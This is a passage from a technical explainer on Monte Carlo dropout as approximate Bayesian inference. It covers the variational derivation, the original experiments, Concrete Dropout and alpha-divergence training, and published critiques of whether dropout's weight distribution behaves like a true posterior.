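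Restricting q to a chosen family is the first approximation, because even perfect optimisation can only find the member of that family closest to the posterior.

### From masks to a distribution over weights

Dropout noise acts on units, but one can describe it just as well as acting on weights. Dropping unit j has the same effect on the next layer as setting column j of that layer's weight matrix to zero. Let M be the ordinary matrix that training adjusts, and let z be the mask, whose entries are 1 with probability 1−p and 0 otherwise. The layer then uses the random matrix

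W = M·diag(z)

where diag(z) has the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Surviving outputs stay unscaled here, as in the original version of dropout.

The layer in the earlier dropout example has outputs (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 3.0) and a drop rate of 0.5. Instead of doubling the surviving outputs, we now double the next unit's weights, to (1.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.4). The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) then gives W = (1.0, 0, −1.0, 0) and a weighted sum of 1.0, the same as before.

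This way of rewriting the noise is exact. Gal and Ghahramani used the distribution of W as their q. Its adjustable parameters are the entries of M, while p stays fixed (later methods learn it). This family is very restricted because each column of W is either zero or the corresponding column of M, independently of the other columns.

### The likelihood term

The expected log-likelihood is a sum over training examples, where each example's term is an average over all masks. Gal and Ghahramani used a Monte Carlo estimate of that average, with a single random mask per example. The estimate is noisy but correct on average, and so is its gradient with respect to M, because the distribution of the masks doesn't depend on M. Using a small batch instead of the full dataset adds noise but no bias, as long as the batch's sum is scaled up to the size of the dataset. Dropout training already performs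 this computation.

For regression, assume that each target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/τ, where τ is the noise precision. Then

−log P(yₙ | xₙ, W) = (τ/2) × (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + constant

so the likelihood term is the usual squared error, multiplied by τ. For classification, the negative log-likelihood is the usual loss itself, and τ is set to 1.

### The divergence term

Under the prior, each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where the length scale l encodes a belief about how smooth the function is. A larger l favours smaller weights and functions that change more slowly.

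The divergence between q and a Gaussian prior is infinite, because q puts all its probability on exact values and the prior gives zero probability to any single exact value. To avoid this, Gal and Ghahramani replaced each exact value in q with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Column j of W then comes from a Gaussian around mⱼ (column j of M) with probability 1−p, and from a Gaussian around zero with probability p.

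The divergence of such a mixture from a Gaussian has no exact formula either. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, approximated it for columns with many entries, where the two narrow Gaussians practically never overlap. Without overlap, the entropy of the mixture doesn't depend on mⱼ, and

KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ (1−p) × (l²/2) × Σⱼ ‖mⱼ‖² + terms that don't depend on M

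where ‖mⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of mⱼ. The remaining terms don't affect the gradient, so training can ignore them. However, one of them contains −log σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. Gal and Ghahramani's answer was to stop just short of zero. With σ = 10⁻³³, log σ is about −76, which is finite, and the blur is so small that a computer in effect rounds it away. (This step is contested, and the next section takes up the objections.)

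### The ordinary dropout loss

It remains to put the two terms together. Reversing the sign turns the objective into something to minimise, and dividing by Nτ, where N is the number of training examples, doesn't move the minimum. The result is

(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ‖M‖², where λ = (1−p)l²/(2Nτ)

This is the standard dropout loss plus weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that practitioners often add anyway. Biases get a similar penalty. Solving for the noise precision gives

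τ = (1−p)l²/(2Nλ)

With 1,000 examples, a drop rate of 0.5, l = 1 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 2.5, so the noise variance is 0.4.

The formula is easy to misuse because conventions differ. The main paper uses p for the keep probability, so its formula has p in place of 1−p. If the loss is the squared error without the factor ½, the 2 in the denominator disappears. Current software also rescales the surviving outputs during training, so the weights it stores are (1−p)M rather than M. This moves 1−p from the numerator to the denominator, which makes τ four times larger at a drop rate of 0.5.

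In practice, people usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. The formula then converts that λ, together with a guess at l, into an estimate of how noisy the data are. If the noise and the prior are fixed, λ should shrink in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows, so someone who keeps the same λ after doubling the data has implicitly doubled the assumed noise variance.

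### Deep Gaussian processes

The paper's main result is that a network with dropout before every weight layer is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process uses the output of one Gaussian process as the input to the next.

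The link comes from a particular covariance function:

K(x, x′) = average of f(w·x + b) × f(w·x′ + b) over random w and b

The Gaussian process treats two inputs as similar if random hidden units respond to them similarly. Replacing the average over infinitely many units with an average over a finite sample turns the Gaussian process into a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights. Variational inference over those weights then leads to the dropout loss, as above. For deeper networks, Gal and Ghahramani repeated this construction layer by layer and chose the covariance functions of the later layers to match.

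In the quoted phrase, "equivalent" describes the relation between the dropout loss and a variational objective, and "approximation" covers the finite number of units, the very restricted q and the approximate divergence. The result doesn't show that q is close to the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani stressed that they made no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout, which is fair because the simplifications are all on the Bayesian side. The Gaussian process isn't essential, since Gal reaches the same loss starting from a neural network with a Gaussian prior on its weights.

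Many real networks don't meet the condition that dropout be applied before every weight layer. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, typically used dropout only in their last layers. Gal interprets such a network as a fixed transformation of the image followed by a small Bayesian network, so the uncertainty estimate does not include uncertainty about the earlier layers' weights.

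The derivation also doesn't guarantee that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Gal and Ghahramani said the dropout model isn't calibrated, because its uncertainty depends on the choice of non-linearity and prior, just as a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its covariance function. They suggested comparing each uncertainty estimate with those for the rest of the data. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15.

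### Monte Carlo dropout

Once q stands in for the posterior, averaging over the posterior means averaging over masks. The procedure, MC dropout, is short:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay.
2. For a new input, draw T masks and run the network once with each, which gives the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T.
3. Use the average output as the prediction.
4. For regression, compute the variance with the formula below. For classification, average the T probability vectors and compute the predictive entropy or the mutual information.

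variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − (average output)²

The first term is the assumed noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). The other two together give the spread of the predictions across masks, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

As an example, treat the unit above as the output of a regression network, with weights (1.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.4), inputs (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 3.0) and a noise variance of 0.4. Five random masks might give:

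| Mask | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4.2 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 |

The average over the five masks is 1.72 and the average of the squares is 4.82, so the variance across masks is 4.82 − 1.72² = 1.87. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 2.27 and a standard deviation of 1.5. All sixteen masks have an average of 1.6 and a variance of 1.86. The five-mask average is closer to 1.6 than usual, since an average over five masks is typically off by about 0.6.

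This method takes T runs per input instead of one, though a graphics processor can do them in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged over masks to check weight scaling. The Bayesian reading added the variance formula and some guidance on where the masks should go. A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every time step, and the ensemble reading leaves open whether to draw a new mask at each step. On the Bayesian reading, the weights are one draw from q, so the same mask must stay in place for the whole sequence. The Bayesian reading also implies using dropout after convolutional layers. Gal found that weight scaling performs poorly there and that averaging over masks solves the problem.

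### The original experiments

The 2016 paper tested MC dropout on ten regression datasets against two methods designed for Bayesian networks: Alex Graves's variational method of 2011, and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which Hernández-Lobato and Adams had introduced in 2015. The main networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units. The comparison used two scores. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures only the prediction, and lower is better. Test log-likelihood also depends on the stated uncertainty, and higher is better. Four of the ten datasets show the pattern:

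| Dataset | RMSE: Graves | RMSE: PBP | RMSE: dropout | Log-lik.: Graves | Log-lik.: PBP | Log-lik.: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

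Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the best or equal-best RMSE on all but Yacht. It took no extra work to implement, and its total running time was similar to that of PBP.

This result is weaker evidence for the quality of the posterior than it seems, though. The drop rates were only 0.05 and 0.005, so the masks added very little noise. Gal and Ghahramani also tuned τ directly for log-likelihood on validation data. When they repeated the Boston experiment with a drop rate of zero, which leaves only the tuned constant noise, the log-likelihood was −2.59, almost exactly the same as PBP's. The masks improved it by 0.13, but most of the lead over Graves's method remained without them.

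Training time and network size also affected the error. With ten times as many passes through the data, the RMSE on the Energy Efficiency dataset fell from 1.66 to 1.09, and with a second hidden layer it fell to 0.47. Both drops were much larger than the gap between dropout and PBP, which was 0.14 on that dataset.

In a second experiment, networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units were trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO₂ from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and then tested on extrapolation. None of them captured the seasonal cycle. At a point far beyond the data, ordinary dropout with weight scaling predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's prediction was just as poor, but the spread of its sampled predictions increased with distance from the data, as it did for a Gaussian process. The spread grew this way only with rectified linear units.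 With tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded and was so small that the plot shows eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

A companion test on reconstructed solar irradiance removed stretches from the middle of the series. MC dropout interpolated well, and the spread of its predictions increased in the gaps, but Gal wrote that it considerably underestimated the uncertainty. He used the result as a warning about variational methods in general.

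In the best-known illustration, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a digit 1 from MNIST in twelve steps. They classified the images with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using a drop rate of 0.5 before its last layer only. It labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. Across 100 dropout masks, the probabilities for the middle images were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A system could have used that spread to decide to pass those images to a person. But the experiment used only one digit and did not measure how often the spread identifies mistakes.

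The last experiment used the uncertainty to make decisions. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, with a reward for reaching red circles and a penalty for green ones. The baseline agent explored by making random moves, less often as training went on. The dropout agent used Thompson sampling, which means it drew one model from the posterior and acted as if that model were true. With dropout, this takes only one run of the network with one mask per action. The dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches after the initial period of random moves, compared with 175 batches for the baseline, but stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the agent still sampling random moves when the baseline had almost stopped. One would expect samples from a true posterior to vary less as evidence accumulates.

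### Gaussian variational dropout

This scheme also works if the masks are replaced with Gaussian noise. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied units by noise with mean 1 and variance α, which gives a different q. Each weight is w = mε, where ε is the random multiplier, so it has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance αm². Setting α = p/(1−p) matches the variance of dropout.

In 2015, in parallel with Gal and Ghahramani's work, Kingma, Salimans and Welling found that the log-uniform prior suits this noise. Under this prior, log|w| is equally likely to lie anywhere on the number line. Multiplying ε by m shifts log|w| by log|m|, and a shift doesn't change the divergence from a uniform distribution. The divergence therefore depends on α but not on m, so it adds nothing to the gradient for the weights. For a fixed α, training with Gaussian noise and no weight decay is then variational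 inference, without the blurring that binary masks required. Because the divergence depends on α, training can also learn the noise level. However, the prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution in the usual sense.

The choice between masks and Gaussian noise seems to matter little in practice. Gal compared several forms of q on a small, noisy regression problem, using networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Dropout and Gaussian noise gave practically identical uncertainty. Two more flexible families, an independent Gaussian for each weight and a mixture of two Gaussians with adjustable widths, seemed to underfit the data, although they didn't in networks with 128 units per layer. A more flexible family may contain a better approximation to the posterior, but training may not find it.

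### Training with alpha-divergences

One can also keep the masks and change the measure of closeness between q and the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.5 to each of two weight settings, and q puts all its probability on one of them. KL(q ‖ posterior) is then log 2, or 0.69, a modest penalty for missing half the posterior, while the reverse divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), is infinite. Variational inference uses KL(q ‖ posterior), so it tends to fit one part of the posterior and be overconfident.

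Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, addressed this with a family of divergences that runs from one KL divergence to the other as a number α goes from 0 to 1. (This α has nothing to do with the noise variance above.) Their method runs each training example through K masks, computes the ordinary losses ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K and combines them as

loss = −(1/α) × log[ (1/K) Σₖ exp(−αℓₖ) ]

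plus weight decay. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the losses, which is what ordinary dropout minimises. With K = 1 it is ordinary dropout for any α. For a classifier with α = 1, it is the loss of the averaged prediction. The derivation needs α to be small compared with the number of training examples, and the logarithm of a sampled average is slightly biased, so K shouldn't be too small. Li and Gal mostly used ten masks.

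Suppose two masks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| α | Combined loss | Share of the gradient for the 0.9 mask | Share for the 0.1 mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 90% | 10% |

A larger α penalizes disagreement between subnetworks less, and a subnetwork that gets an example badly wrong receives less correction if another gets it right. The spread across masks can therefore persist through training. Dropout boosting followed a similar principle and lost dropout's advantage in accuracy. On Li and Gal's regression benchmarks, however, α = 0.5 and α = 1 improved the log-likelihood compared with ordinary dropout training, while the prediction error stayed about the same.

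## Is the distribution that dropout produces a real posterior?

The variational derivation does not show how well dropout's distribution over weights fits the posterior. Critics have since questioned whether this distribution behaves like a posterior and whether the measure of closeness between the two is defined. For Gaussian noise, they have also questioned whether a posterior exists.

### More data should narrow a posterior

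Samples from a true posterior should disagree less as evidence accumulates, and Ian Osband argued in 2016 that dropout's samples don't behave this way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an error in that derivation and stated the general point as Lemma 1. Dropout training looks for the weights that minimise

average loss over examples and masks + R(weights)

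where R is a fixed regulariser such as weight decay. If every example appears twice, the average stays the same, and so do the best weights. The drop rate is fixed too, so the distribution of predictions doesn't change. Seeing a dataset once and seeing it a thousand times therefore lead to the same uncertainty. In Bayesian inference, a thousand observations count for more than one, even if they all have the same value. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but the problem behind it is general, because the drop rate doesn't depend on the data.

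The lemma assumes a fixed regulariser, but the Bayesian derivation prescribes a weight decay λ proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Lemma 1 therefore applies if you tune λ once and keep it, as is common, but not if you follow the prescription. You can't tell from the trained network which was done. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ordinary regularised loss doesn't separate the size of the dataset from the strength of the regulariser.

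Scaling λ correctly doesn't answer the objection, though. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and smaller weights produce less spread across masks, so weakening the decay as data accumulate should widen the spread slightly, if it has any effect.

### A network with one layer

*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2021) confirms this in the simplest case, a network of K units that always output 1. Its prediction f is the sum of the weights of the units that a mask keeps, without rescaling. Its task is to estimate the mean of noisy numbers whose average is ȳ.

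All the units are interchangeable, so their weights should converge to the same value w. The number of units kept has mean K(1−p) and variance Kp(1−p), which gives

mean of f = wK(1−p)

variance of f = w²Kp(1−p)

The average squared distance between f and ȳ is the variance plus the squared error of the mean:

w²Kp(1−p) + (wK(1−p) − ȳ)²

Noise in the individual numbers only adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't move the minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and dividing by 2K(1−p) leaves wp + wK(1−p) − ȳ = 0. The best weight and the resulting variance are therefore

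w = ȳ/(K(1−p) + p)

variance of f = Kp(1−p)ȳ²/(K(1−p) + p)²

Neither formula contains the number of examples or the amount of noise. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.05 at a drop rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by training such networks on 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 or 10. The table compares their results with the exact posterior variance of the mean under a broad prior, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200.

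| Noise (standard deviation) | Exact posterior variance | Dropout at 0.2: formula | Dropout at 0.2: trained | Dropout at 0.5: formula | Dropout at 0.5: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

The exact variance is a hundred times larger for the noisier data, but the trained networks' variance is at most a third larger. That difference probably comes from imperfect training that left the weights slightly unequal, since a million sampled masks per network leave very little sampling error. Raising the drop rate from 0.2 to 0.5 changed the networks' variance far more than the noise did.

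Weight decay with the prescribed 1/N scaling adds one term to the denominator of w, which becomes K(1−p) + p + l²/(Nτ). Lemma 1 doesn't strictly apply with this scaling, but the dropout variance still doesn't shrink with more data. With l = 1, τ = 1 and a drop rate of 0.5, it is 0.198 after one example and 0.199 after 10,000, while the exact posterior variance falls from about 1 to 0.0001.

The standard deviation in this formula is proportional to ȳ, so it also depends on the zero point of the measurement scale. A temperature of 10 °C is 283 K, so a network that predicts it in kelvins would have a standard deviation 28 times as large as one that predicts it in degrees Celsius.

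### Networks with hidden layers

A single linear layer may be a special case. Gal pointed out that a fixed variance in the weights doesn't imply a fixed variance in the predictions, because later layers can increase or reduce the variation that reaches them. In principle, a deep network could learn to narrow the spread of its predictions even at a constant drop rate.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested this on a small non-linear network with one input and one output, trained on 32,000 samples. In one experiment, the targets were noisy values around a constant 0.5. When the output layer had a bias, training set all the weights to zero and stored the 0.5 in the bias, so the spread disappeared. Without that bias, the spread was the same for all inputs and larger at the higher drop rate. On other functions, with noise-free data and no output bias, the spread grew with the size of the output.

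A spread of zero is nearly right for a constant estimated from 32,000 samples, but it isn't a result of the sample size. Training penalises disagreement between masks, and the bias lets the network remove that disagreement without fitting the data any worse. Adding a bias to the one-layer network above has the same effect, and its best weights are then zero after a single example.

Osband and colleagues plotted the spread of the dropout distribution for a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and it didn't converge as the amount of data grew. Networks trained on resampled versions of the data, as in bagging, gave much more sensible results.

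A spread that never narrows is a problem for an agent that uses it to explore. Osband and colleagues considered a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws one mask per machine, compares the two estimates and plays the machine with the higher one. Mistakes become increasingly rare with a proper posterior, but with dropout there is always some chance that the mask for the better machine drops all its units, so the agent keeps making mistakes at a steady rate.

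That particular event is extremely unlikely in a large network, and Osband and colleagues call their bound very conservative. The one-layer formulas give a better idea of how often the agent chooses wrongly. If the machines pay out 50% and 60% of the time and the drop rate is 0.5, an agent with 20 units per machine picks the worse one about 28% of the time, however long it has played. With 500 units per machine, it does so about 0.2% of the time.

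Dropout also scaled badly on the paper's harder exploration tasks, in which an agent has to take a long series of correct steps before it gets any reward. The drop rate may not be the only cause, because the paper also shows that a common way of training an agent's value estimates loses uncertainty from one step to the next, even with exact inference.

### Learning the drop rate

The main reply to the criticism of fixed drop rates is to let training change the rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the criticism, call the problem a degeneracy, and thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and then it can't fit the data. If the rate is a parameter of the approximating distribution, training can reduce the spread by lowering the rate instead.

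To do this, the loss must include a part of the divergence that ordinary dropout can ignore. For a layer with K units subject to dropout, the divergence from the prior is, up to a constant,

(1−p) × (l²/2) × ‖M‖² − K × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

The entropy H(p) is highest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the drop rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. The data pull it towards zero, because masks add error to the predictions. The effect of the data grows with more examples while the entropy term stays the same, so the best drop rate falls as the dataset grows. Gal had already proved that it goes to zero in Bayesian linear regression with unlimited data.

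Falling to zero isn't the same as falling at the right speed. In the one-layer network, the masks add an average squared error of ȳ²p/(K(1−p) + p) at the best weights. Balancing this against the entropy term for K = 500, ȳ = 10, l = 1 and a noise variance of 1 gives:

| Examples | Best drop rate | Dropout variance | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.0002 |
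| 20,000 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |

With a learned drop rate, the spread does narrow, but it is far too wide at first and far too narrow later. The exact variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas the learned drop rate eventually shrinks exponentially. This is consistent with a remark by Osband and colleagues that Concrete Dropout has no guaranteed rate of convergence or bound on its error relative to exact inference.

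Learning the rate by gradient descent also requires a technical trick. A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so there is no useful gradient with respect to p. Gal and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version based on the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name. For each unit, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes

z = sigmoid([log(p/(1−p)) + log(u/(1−u))]/t)

and multiplies the unit's output by 1−z. The temperature t is small, 0.1 in their code, so z is nearly always close to 0 or 1. With p = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.9 gives z = 0.9997 and in effect drops the unit, while u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001 and keeps it. Only draws close to 0.8 give values in between.

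In a test on noisy data from a straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The spread of the predictions also fell. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed relatively little. A simulated agent that had to balance a pendulum became less uncertain with each episode and matched the reward of an agent with a hand-picked rate.

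The gains on standard benchmarks were small or mixed. When labelling every pixel in road scenes, overlap with the correct labels rose from 67.2% to 67.4%, and calibration improved. On nine regression datasets, learned drop rates and ordinary dropout had almost equal average ranks. Learned rates gave a much better log-likelihood on Energy Efficiency (−0.84 against −1.48) and a clearly worse one on Concrete Strength (−3.12 against −2.82). These regression scores were measured after a final refit of the noise level. Without it, learned rates did worse than ordinary dropout on eight of the nine datasets. The main practical benefit of learning the rates is that one training run replaces a search over them.

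The variational objective may not be the right criterion for choosing the drop rate. In earlier experiments, Gal trained networks at several fixed rates and compared the objective with the test log-likelihood. The two agreed when the assumed noise variance was 0.02 or 0.05. At 0.1, a drop rate of 0.5 gave a better objective value than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. One explanation Gal considered is that the drop rate is part of the model rather than the approximation. Changing the rate would then change the posterior itself, so a better objective value wouldn't necessarily mean a closer approximation to the posterior.

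### Point masses

At any drop rate, binary masks allow only a finite number of weight settings, all determined by a single weight vector. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, illustrated this with a model that adds up ten bumps at fixed positions, each multiplied by its own weight. They drew the true weights at random, generated noisy data from them and fitted the model with dropout. None of the weight vectors produced by the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks matched the true one, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. The dropout distribution's divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, while several Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

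This test shows less than it seems to, because any finite set of models fails it. In the same experiment, a single best-fitting weight vector also got a probability of zero and an infinite divergence. A deep ensemble would get the same result, as would a million samples from the exact posterior, even though those samples would be an excellent basis for predictions. Even the Gaussian approximations give the exact true weights a probability of zero, but they have a positive probability density there, which a set of isolated points can't have.

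The positions of the points are a more serious problem. Suppose many measurements at the input (1, 1) show that two weights add up to 3, but not how the 3 splits between them. The posterior is then a narrow band along the line w₁ + w₂ = 3. If the trained weights are (2, 1), dropout at a rate of 0.5, with rescaling, turns them into (4, 2), (4, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0). Their predictions are 6, 4, 2 and 0, all of which the data rule out. With hundreds of units, such errors largely cancel out in the prediction, but the masks still put the points outside the region where the posterior is high. Le Folgoc and colleagues call the dropout distribution's many separate peaks a design artefact, because they appear even when the true posterior has only one.

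Dropout can also be interpreted as changing the model instead of approximating the original posterior. Each weight gets a random on/off switch, which expresses a prior belief that many weights are zero. Full Bayesian inference would use the data to learn both the weights and which switches are likely to be on. Dropout finds one best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior. On this reading, it is unsurprising that dropout's distribution doesn't narrow with more data, because the data never update the distribution of the switches. Concrete Dropout updates it a little, by learning one shared dropout rate per layer.

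Gaps between the points matter in continual learning, where a model learns from one dataset after another. In Bayesian learning, the posterior from the first dataset becomes the prior for the second. A weight setting with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, no matter how well it fits the new data. Osawa and colleagues consider MC dropout unsuitable for continual learning for this reason.

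### Gaussian dropout and the missing posterior

Gaussian noise on individual weights avoids isolated points, but its Bayesian version generally has no posterior, as Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) proved in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*. The cause is the log-uniform prior it relies on, whose density is C/|w|.

A posterior exists only if the integral of the likelihood times the prior over all weights is finite. In ordinary networks, setting one weight to zero doesn't make the data impossible, and the likelihood changes continuously with the weight. With any amount of ordinary data, the likelihood therefore stays above some positive number r in a small interval around zero. The integral over that interval is at least r times the integral of the prior, C/|w|, which is infinite.

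One could truncate the prior so that log|w| lies between −b and b. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) showed that the posterior then depends on the cutoff. Its example is logistic regression with one weight and one observation, a positive label at x = 1. The posterior mean of the weight is about 15 for b = 5 and about 1,100 for b = 10. Widening the interval in other ways can make the mean approach zero or any chosen positive number.

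Training with this prior still works because the loss remains well behaved. Hron and colleagues reinterpret the training as ordinary fitting with a penalty that favours large noise relative to the weights. The method can therefore predict well, but its uncertainty estimates do not have their usual Bayesian meaning. This objection does not apply to dropout with binary masks, because it uses a proper Gaussian prior.

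### Repairing the divergence

Binary masks put all the probability on isolated points, so the divergence has no finite value. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by blurring the points slightly. Gal later proposed keeping the points sharp and restricting the prior to a fine grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent. Neither fix is satisfying by itself, because the divergence grows without limit as the blur shrinks or the grid gets finer.

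Hron and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same limit if one subtracts a suitable quantity at each step. That quantity grows to infinity but doesn't depend on the weights, so subtracting it doesn't change which weights are best. The limit is the *quasi-KL divergence*:

QKL(q ‖ posterior) = average of log(q(w)/posterior density at w) over weights drawn from q

It looks like the ordinary formula, but here q(w) is the probability of a point and the denominator is a density. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the one dropout training already uses, so the repair gives the dropout loss a sound mathematical basis without changing how networks are trained.

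Unlike the KL divergence, the quasi-KL divergence can be negative, and a low value doesn't necessarily mean that q is close to the posterior. The training objective is also no longer a lower bound on log P(D), so using it to choose the prior can favour settings that only suit the dropout distribution. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users of dropout have to find the length scale by trial and error on validation data.

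They also tested the new measure on a problem with a known solution, approximating a Gaussian distribution by one confined to fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variance, gave the best approximation. If a two-dimensional Gaussian has variances of 4 and 1 along its axes, the best one-dimensional approximation lies along the first axis and has a variance of 4. This is sensible, but it loses all the uncertainty along the second axis.

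### What an inexact posterior can still do

Dropout does not produce the exact posterior, but neither does any other method that is practical for large networks. Lemma 1 also applies to plain deep ensembles, because duplicating the data does not change the best weights for each member. Osband and colleagues also list these ensembles as failing to concentrate. Whether an inexact distribution is useful depends on what it is used for.

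A system that picks out the least certain predictions for a person to check only needs to rank them correctly by uncertainty, so an error in the distribution's overall width does no harm. In linear regression, for example, the variance across dropout masks is proportional to p/(1−p), where p is the drop rate. For given weights, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore multiplies the variance by nine for every input and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the width also matters, validation data can help to set it.

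No single correction factor can remove the link between spread and output size. A network that predicts house prices could assign high uncertainty to expensive houses just because they are expensive, even if it was trained on thousands of them. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because non-linear layers after the last mask can weaken that link.

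An agent that must decide when to stop exploring needs its uncertainty to shrink as it learns, so a good ranking of uncertainties isn't enough. A fixed dropout rate doesn't ensure that shrinkage. A learned rate makes the spread of predictions shrink, but anyone reading the result as a probability still has to check it against outcomes.

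## Does the spread grow where the model has seen no data?

The spread of MC dropout's predictions doesn't reliably grow on inputs unlike the training data, so a system that uses the spread to send its least certain predictions to a person can miss those inputs. In networks with one hidden layer, the spread can't peak in a gap between two groups of training points. Deeper networks could have such a peak, but ordinary training often doesn't produce one.

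### What the spread should look like

Training data pin a function down where there are many points and leave it free elsewhere. Suppose the unknown function is a random walk whose value changes by a Gaussian amount with variance 1 over each unit of x. We have measured it exactly at x = 0 and x = 4. The exact posterior variance is then:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
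| Variance | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In the gap between two measurements, the function has to fit both, so the variance peaks halfway and then falls. Beyond the last measurement, no more data constrain the function, and the variance keeps growing. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, describe the same two cases for a sine wave. *NOMU* (2021), which proposes a different uncertainty method, requires uncertainty to be high in gaps and to vanish where data are dense.

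The height of the peak depends on the model, since a random walk with larger steps would have a higher peak. Model uncertainty has no ground-truth value, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The cleanest test is therefore to fix a model and a prior, then compare dropout with exact inference in that model.

This is possible only for small problems, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is impractical for large ones. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) describes that method as a frequent reference. The other reference is a Gaussian process, which a Bayesian network with suitable priors approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

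Tests on ordinary held-out data can miss the problem. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared four other methods on a one-dimensional task, and their uncertainty bands were similar inside the training range but visibly different outside it.

### One hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that MC dropout can't represent a peak in a gap if the network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout acts on those units but not on the inputs. The network's output without a mask is

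f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) = max(0, uᵢ·x + vᵢ)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights and bias of hidden unit i. With rescaled masks, each term has an independent random multiplier of variance p/(1−p), so

variance of f(x) = p/(1−p) × Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ(x)²

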